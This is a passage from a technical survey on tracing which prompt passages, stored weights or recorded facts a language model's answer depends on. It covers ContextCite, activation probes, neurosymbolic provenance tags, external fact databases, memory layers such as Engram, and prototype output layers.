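The weights are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether the passages are alternatives or joint premises. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend testing the linear model on selections that it was not fitted to, but that would not distinguish the cases either, because the size of its error would be 2 for every combination in both. Removing one passage at a time does distinguish them, but it gives both passages a score of zero when either is enough.

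Each passage's weight shrinks as more passages state the same answer. If $k$ passages each state it, one of them affects the result only when the random selection leaves out all the others. Its weight is therefore the full effect divided by $2^{k-1}$, or 1/512 of it for ten passages. A sample of 32 selections has only about a 3% chance of including one that leaves out all ten, so ContextCite would probably give them all a weight near zero, although the model might be unable to answer without them. BLIP would return one of the ten as a minimal selection.

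ContextCite cannot remove knowledge stored in the model's weights, which acts like another copy of the information in the prompt. On the altered passages in *Cited but Unused*, ContextCite did no better than chance at identifying whether an answer came from memory or from the prompt.

Some other failures come from the way ContextCite divides the text. If it removes a sentence that introduces Charlie but keeps the next one, which begins with "He", the pronoun may seem to refer to someone else. An answer can also depend on the prompt indirectly. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", it may work out the age from its own first sentence. ContextCite keeps that sentence when it scores the second, so it may find no source for the age.

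### Probes for the prompt or the weights

Another approach is to look for signs of an answer's source in the model's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that does this with a weighted sum. Brink and colleagues trained one on a dataset they call AttriWiki, built so that only one source should be available for each answer:

1. Take a Wikipedia passage and choose names of people, places or other things in it.
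2. Test whether the model can recall each name without seeing the passage.
3. If it can, remove every mention of the name, so that the answer has to come from the weights.
4. If it cannot, leave the name in the passage, so that the answer has to come from the prompt.
5. Add an unfinished sentence that calls for the name, and save the model's activations as it completes the sentence.

This avoids the conflicts between memory and prompt that *Cited but Unused* relied on. The main probe combines the state $h_\ell$ from each layer into one vector and estimates the probability that the answer came from the weights:

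$$p = \sigma\!\left(w \cdot \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell h_\ell + b\right)$$

Training sets the layer weights $\alpha_\ell$, the vector $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability.

On unseen passages, this probe's F1 score, an accuracy measure that balances missed cases and false alarms, was 0.91 to 0.92 at the first word of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the end of the name, depending on the model. A classifier that saw only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording gave some clues, but not enough to explain the probe's scores.

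The probe also transferred to other questions without retraining. It was 92% to nearly 100% accurate on SQuAD, where the answer was in a supplied paragraph, and 96% to nearly 100% accurate on WebQuestions, where there was no paragraph. These figures alone are weaker evidence than they seem, because each dataset had only one correct label, so a probe that merely detected whether a paragraph was present would have done well on both.

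Brink and colleagues tested this possibility by adding irrelevant paragraphs to questions that the model could answer from memory. The probe still attributed 92% of the answers to the weights. But when an unrelated paragraph contained the answer, the probe's score fell to 0.72. The probe therefore responds partly to whether the answer appears in the prompt, even if the surrounding text doesn't support it. On prompts that contradicted the model's memory, the probe's F1 score was between 0.77 and 0.81.

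Attribution is hardest when the answer is both stored in the model and stated in the paragraph. The probe attributed 87% of these answers to the prompt. Brink and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models favor the prompt, but nobody knows the correct labels, and the probe might have detected only that the answer appeared in the paragraph.

Abbas and colleagues had a similar problem with their most successful method, which measures how much the passages change the model's predictions at the disputed number. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value for 220 claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of them, so the model's knowledge of a fact was weak evidence that it had used that fact.

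Even a perfect probe would identify only the kind of source. For the Dallas question, it would attribute "Austin" to the weights whether the model had used Texas as an intermediate step or relied on the direct association. To identify particular facts, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, trained a model to write out facts missing from the prompt. They gave these facts to a separate, frozen model and rewarded the first model if the frozen one then answered correctly. A correct answer shows that the facts and the prompt together were enough for the frozen model, but not which facts a model uses when it answers without writing them down.

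### An answer from memory with a page that agrees

In one example from Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B said that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 and cited two passages, although they had changed the date in the passages to 1866. Suppose that the model also relied only on memory before the change, when the passages agreed with it, and that it cited one page. The tests would treat that original citation differently:

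| Test | What it would find | Does the citation pass? |
|---|---|---|
| AIS and citation recall | The page gives the date 1037 | Yes |
| Citation precision | The page supports the statement by itself | Yes |
| Removing the page | The model still answers 1037 | No |
| ContextCite | The page has a weight near zero | No |
| Changing the date on the page | The model still answers 1037 | No |
| Copying words from the answer into another passage | The citation may or may not move | Uncertain |
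| Probe | The answer should come from the weights, but the date in the prompt may mislead the probe | Uncertain |

*ProvenAI* (2026) separately scores the answer, the citations and the effect of removing a source. With a single overall score, readers could miss that a citation is accurate but did not influence the answer.

The failed tests would not prove that the model had ignored the page, because it could have read the date there and also been able to recall it, as in the pandas example. Changing the date is more informative, because the page and the model's memory then give different answers. But 1866 is 829 years too late, so a model that normally used the page might have rejected it. Changing the date to 1040 would be a fairer test.

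If the model then answered 1040, the test would show that the page could override its memory, but not that the model had taken the date from the page when page and memory agreed. If it still answered 1037, memory would be the better explanation, but the test would not show whether the model had recalled the date directly or worked it out from other stored facts.

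## Models built to record which facts they use

Activation patching, influence functions and knowledge editing are attempts to reconstruct which facts an already trained model used. An eager database system doesn't need this reconstruction because it records provenance while the query runs. Several kinds of model keep a similar record, and the closest to a database are programs that combine a neural network with logical rules.

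### Logical rules that carry tags

*Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) introduces a programming language for such systems. A neural network takes an image or a text and outputs facts, each with a probability. Rules in an extended version of Datalog then combine these facts to derive new ones, each with a semiring tag. A tag that listed every derivation could become very large, so Scallop can keep only the $k$ most likely proofs of each fact, with $k$ set to 1 by default. A proof here is a set of facts sufficient to derive the conclusion, much like a witness.

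Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues (2025), in *Lobster*, built a faster version that runs on graphics processors and never keeps more than one proof. Suppose a network reads some text and outputs the three Dallas records, with the trust scores from the database example as their probabilities: 0.9 for $l$ (Dallas is in Texas), 0.8 for $c$ (Austin is the capital of Texas) and 0.5 for $d$ (the direct link). Lobster would find the proof of "Austin" in three steps:

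1. Each record starts with itself as its only proof.
2. The join merges the proofs of $l$ and $c$ into $\{l, c\}$, with a probability of 0.72.
3. The union compares $\{l, c\}$ with $\{d\}$ and keeps the likelier one, $\{l, c\}$.

The tag is a valid witness, but it omits the alternative. If someone deleted $l$ and reran the program, the answer would still be "Austin", but its tag would be $\{d\}$.

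Keeping one proof at each step can also produce a witness with unnecessary facts. Suppose a rule requires someone to live in Texas and be over 18. A driving licence proves both with a probability of 0.5, and an electricity bill proves only residence, with a probability of 0.6. The program would keep the bill for residence and the licence for age, and merge them into a proof with a probability of 0.3, even though the licence alone would have been enough, with a probability of 0.5.

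These systems can be more accurate than purely neural ones when a task has clear rules. In Pathfinder, where the task is to say whether dashed lines connect two dots in an image, the combined approach was 87.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for neural methods. Li and colleagues also trained a program to play a maze game, and it reached a 99.4% success rate after 50 practice games. A neural network without rules reached 84.9% after 50,000. The main drawbacks are that training is slow (Scallop took 41 hours on Pathfinder and Lobster took 32) and that somebody has to write the rules, which would be very hard for open-ended questions.

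The rules have no other source of facts, so deleting every proof of an answer always removes the answer. But the record starts only at the network's output, so if a language model supplied $l$ from its weights, the tag would identify $l$ without showing how the model arrived at it. The model might have recalled that Dallas is in Texas, or guessed it from the mention of Austin, and telling these apart would again require the methods for ordinary models.

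### Facts in an external store

Another approach keeps the language model but moves its facts into a database. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) had a model mark up about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The model extracted 54.6 million facts, each with an entity, a relation and a value (such as Napoleon, date of birth, 15 August 1769), and added lookup calls to the text where those facts were needed.

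They then trained new models on this text but left the looked-up values out of the training loss. This trained the models to look up a value and use it, but not to predict it. When such a model answers a question, it writes a lookup call, and the system finds the entry with the most similar embedding and adds its value to the text. This leaves a readable record of each lookup call and the value it returned.

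Their model with 382 million parameters scored 31.9% on FactScore, which measures the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. An ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text scored 14.0%, and the much larger Llama 2 7B scored 34.0%. The method requires annotated training text, and its lookup calls add tokens to every run. The search can also return the wrong entry, and the method does not currently cover questions that combine several facts.

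Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on a set of questions about 200 invented authors by removing the database entries for 5% of the data. The model's answers then showed no statistically significant difference from those of a model that had never learned the deleted facts. The deletion did not harm the model's other knowledge.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, store facts for existing models instead of training new ones. Each of their "Knowledge Objects" records a fact's subject, predicate, object and source. The system looks up a Knowledge Object by its exact subject and predicate. This helps distinguish similar facts, such as how strongly one drug inhibits two different proteins. On examples chosen to be easy to confuse, embedding search ranked the right fact first only 20% of the time, while exact matching always did. Deleting an entry could also make embedding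 search return a similar one in its place.

Looking up a fact with Knowledge Objects cost \$0.002 per question, compared with \$0.57 for putting 7,000 facts in the prompt of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Claude found single facts with 100% accuracy either way. Only 19 questions required combining facts, and Knowledge Objects got 15 of them right (78.9%), compared with 6 (31.6%) for the long prompt.

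A log of exact lookups can also show how the system combined facts. For the Dallas question, the log might contain a lookup of Dallas's state that returned "Texas", followed by a lookup of the capital of Texas that returned "Austin". The second lookup's subject is the value the first one returned, which is good evidence that the system used the facts jointly, as in the product $l \cdot c$.

### When the weights hold the same fact

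The main objection to these designs is that a logged lookup shows that the model had access to a fact, not that it relied on it. The model's weights may contain the same fact, just as a model can cite a page that agrees with what it already remembers. Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving the values out of the training loss. They then tested the same model with its database switched off:

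| Model with 382 million parameters | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Model with its database | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Same model without its database | 12.8% | 38.5% |

T-REx tests whether a model can fill in the missing fact in a short statement. Without its database, the model kept about two-thirds of its score, so it might often give the same answer after a record is deleted. On FactScore, it did almost as well without the database as the ordinary model did, which suggests that its weights held nearly as much of what this test measures.

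Some of the remaining answers were probably guesses. One statement describes Jaideep Sahni as an Indian "[MASK]", and a model gets credit if the right answer, "actor", is among its first five. But a model that guesses correctly has still reached the answer without relying on the record.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights, but they give evidence that their training reduces it. On the data about invented authors, an ordinarily trained model soon learned to predict the values, while their model still predicted them poorly. That test favoured their method, though, because the facts were new to the model. Facts about real people appear in many sentences, and the annotation probably doesn't cover every one.

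The objection also combines two questions, whether the record produced the answer and whether the model would have given the same answer without it. Deleting the record tests only the second, so the answer could stay the same even though the log correctly identified the record as its source. As with citations, replacing the record is a better test of whether the model used it. Replacing a false value is also a safer correction than deleting it, because after a deletion the model might fall back on the same false value in its weights.

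### Lookup tables inside the network

A model can also learn its own lookup table in training. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) developed an efficient way to search such a table, and Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, used it in much larger models. They replaced up to three of a transformer's MLP layers with memory layers. Each memory layer compares the current state with millions of learned keys, selects the slots $I$ with the best matches, and outputs

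$$y = \sum_{i \in I} s_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the value in slot $i$ and $s_i$ is its weight. An ordinary MLP layer adds up values in a similar way, but usually from far more neurons at once. To avoid comparing every key, the layer builds each one from two halves, so two lists of 4,096 half-keys can address 16.8 million slots.

The extra arithmetic is negligible, but the layer has to fetch a lot of data from memory. Adding the memory to a model with 373 million parameters also improved factual recall, raising its score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 17.7 to 28.1. Replacing more than three MLP layers made the models worse, so much of the ordinary network has to stay, and that part can store facts too.

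A program could log exactly which slots a run used, but the slot numbers would have no labels describing what the slots hold. Training does not require a slot to hold one whole fact, so deleting a slot might weaken several facts without completely removing any of them.

The addresses are easier to read in Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, use the last two or three tokens of the text as the address. At the end of "Princess of Wales", for example, the model looks up "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales". A hash function turns each phrase into row numbers in several tables. Unrelated phrases can share a row, and a row may not suit the context, so the model multiplies what it retrieves by a gate between 0 and 1:

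$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar{h}_t \cdot \bar{k}_t}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{h}_t$ is the model's rescaled state at position $t$, $\bar{k}_t$ is a rescaled key computed from the retrieved rows, and $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. If the rows fit the context poorly, the gate is close to 0, so the rows have little effect.

Engram scored 50.7 on TriviaQA, while a model with the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation scored 48.8. Engram also did better on reasoning tests. Keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in a computer's main memory slowed the model by less than 3%.

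Switching off the whole table left only 29% to 44% of the original performance on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a recent model that uses Engram. The model lost 36.8 of its 52.4 points on PopQA, a test of facts about obscure subjects. Part of the loss could come from running the model in a way it was never trained for. The tests also don't show which rows matter for a given answer, only that factual answers depend on the table in general.

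A list of the rows a model read would be a poor guide to which rows mattered. Chen and colleagues estimated each lookup's importance from its gate and the size of the retrieved vector. In one group of tables, common rows accounted for 32% of lookups but only 3.8% of the total importance. The same row could also matter much more in one sentence than in another. For the phrase "a good", a measure of the gate's strength was 57 times higher in "key to a good holiday" than in "there is a good and clear reason". A useful log would therefore have to include the gates. Even then, this kind of importance measures how much errors in a row would disturb the layer's output, which may differ from the row's effect on the answer.

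*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested particular entries by changing facts in LongCat-Flash-Lite, another model with a table of this kind, editing only the table. After 2,000 edits, the model gave the new answer to 99.5% of the edited prompts and 97.0% of reworded prompts. Switching off the changes for one fact nearly always removed its new answer, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen changes had no effect.

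This is good evidence that the new answers relied on the edited entries, but weaker evidence about the original answers. With the edits switched off, the model went back to favouring the old fact, which could have come from the table's original entries or from the rest of the network.

The entries also don't match facts one to one. An entry for "of Alex" could affect any fact about Alex, and different wordings of one fact may use different entries. To change a fact, Cai and colleagues had to edit the entries for several wordings together, making smaller changes to entries that many texts share.

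Another limit is that a model answering the Dallas question without writing out its steps cannot look up any entry for Texas, because the prompt never contains the word "Texas". The model would have to get the capital from an entry for a phrase about Dallas or from its ordinary weights, and if it used the weights, the log would omit $c$. The results of Cai and colleagues fit this. On the multi-step questions of MQuAKE, their edited model was nearly three times as accurate as the best alternative when it wrote out its reasoning, but about as accurate as a model edited by ordinary fine-tuning when it had to answer directly.

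### Pointing to training examples

Other networks learn to identify the training data behind a prediction. This is less like looking up a fact in a database, because a training example is not a stored fact. *Provenance Networks* (Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis, 2025) applies this approach to images. In one design, the network identifies a training image and copies its label as the answer, so changing the label would change the answer.

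This design greatly reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained to identify individual training images classified only 30.3% of new photographs correctly. This rose to 65.1% when half of the training targets were other images from the same class, but the network then identified fewer than half of its own training images. The design also needs one output per training example. With 60,000 images, the last layer had 123 million of the network's 129 million parameters, so the design would be impractical for the billions of passages that a language model learns from.

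A design with two branches was much more accurate, at 83.2%. One branch classifies the image and the other selects a training example. The example may resemble the new image, but the classifying branch doesn't use it, so deleting it from the list would leave the answer unchanged.

PRISM applies a related idea to language models. Ley and Adebayo (2025), in *PRISM*, describe it on behalf of Guide Labs, the company that developed it. They change only the output layer, which compares the model's final state with up to 16,384 learned vectors called prototypes. Each prototype represents a cluster of similar training passages. The logits then split exactly into

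$$W r + \sum_i \alpha_i\, W p_i$$

where $p_i$ is a prototype, $\alpha_i$ is how strongly it matches, $W$ is the usual output matrix and $r$ is the part of the final state that the prototypes miss. The company reports results within 5% of ordinary models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, and less than 2% extra training time.

More than half of the prototypes represent word forms and grammar, and only about 5% represent named entities. A prototype for American cities might therefore contribute to "Austin" even if none of its passages says that Austin is the capital of Texas. The split also covers only the last layer, so it would not include a separate term for a "Texas" step earlier in the network.

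The company demonstrates that suppressing a prototype's contribution changes the logits by a known amount. But deleting the prototype from the model would leave the logits and the answer unchanged, because the remainder $r$ is whatever the prototypes leave unexplained and would then include the deleted prototype's contribution.
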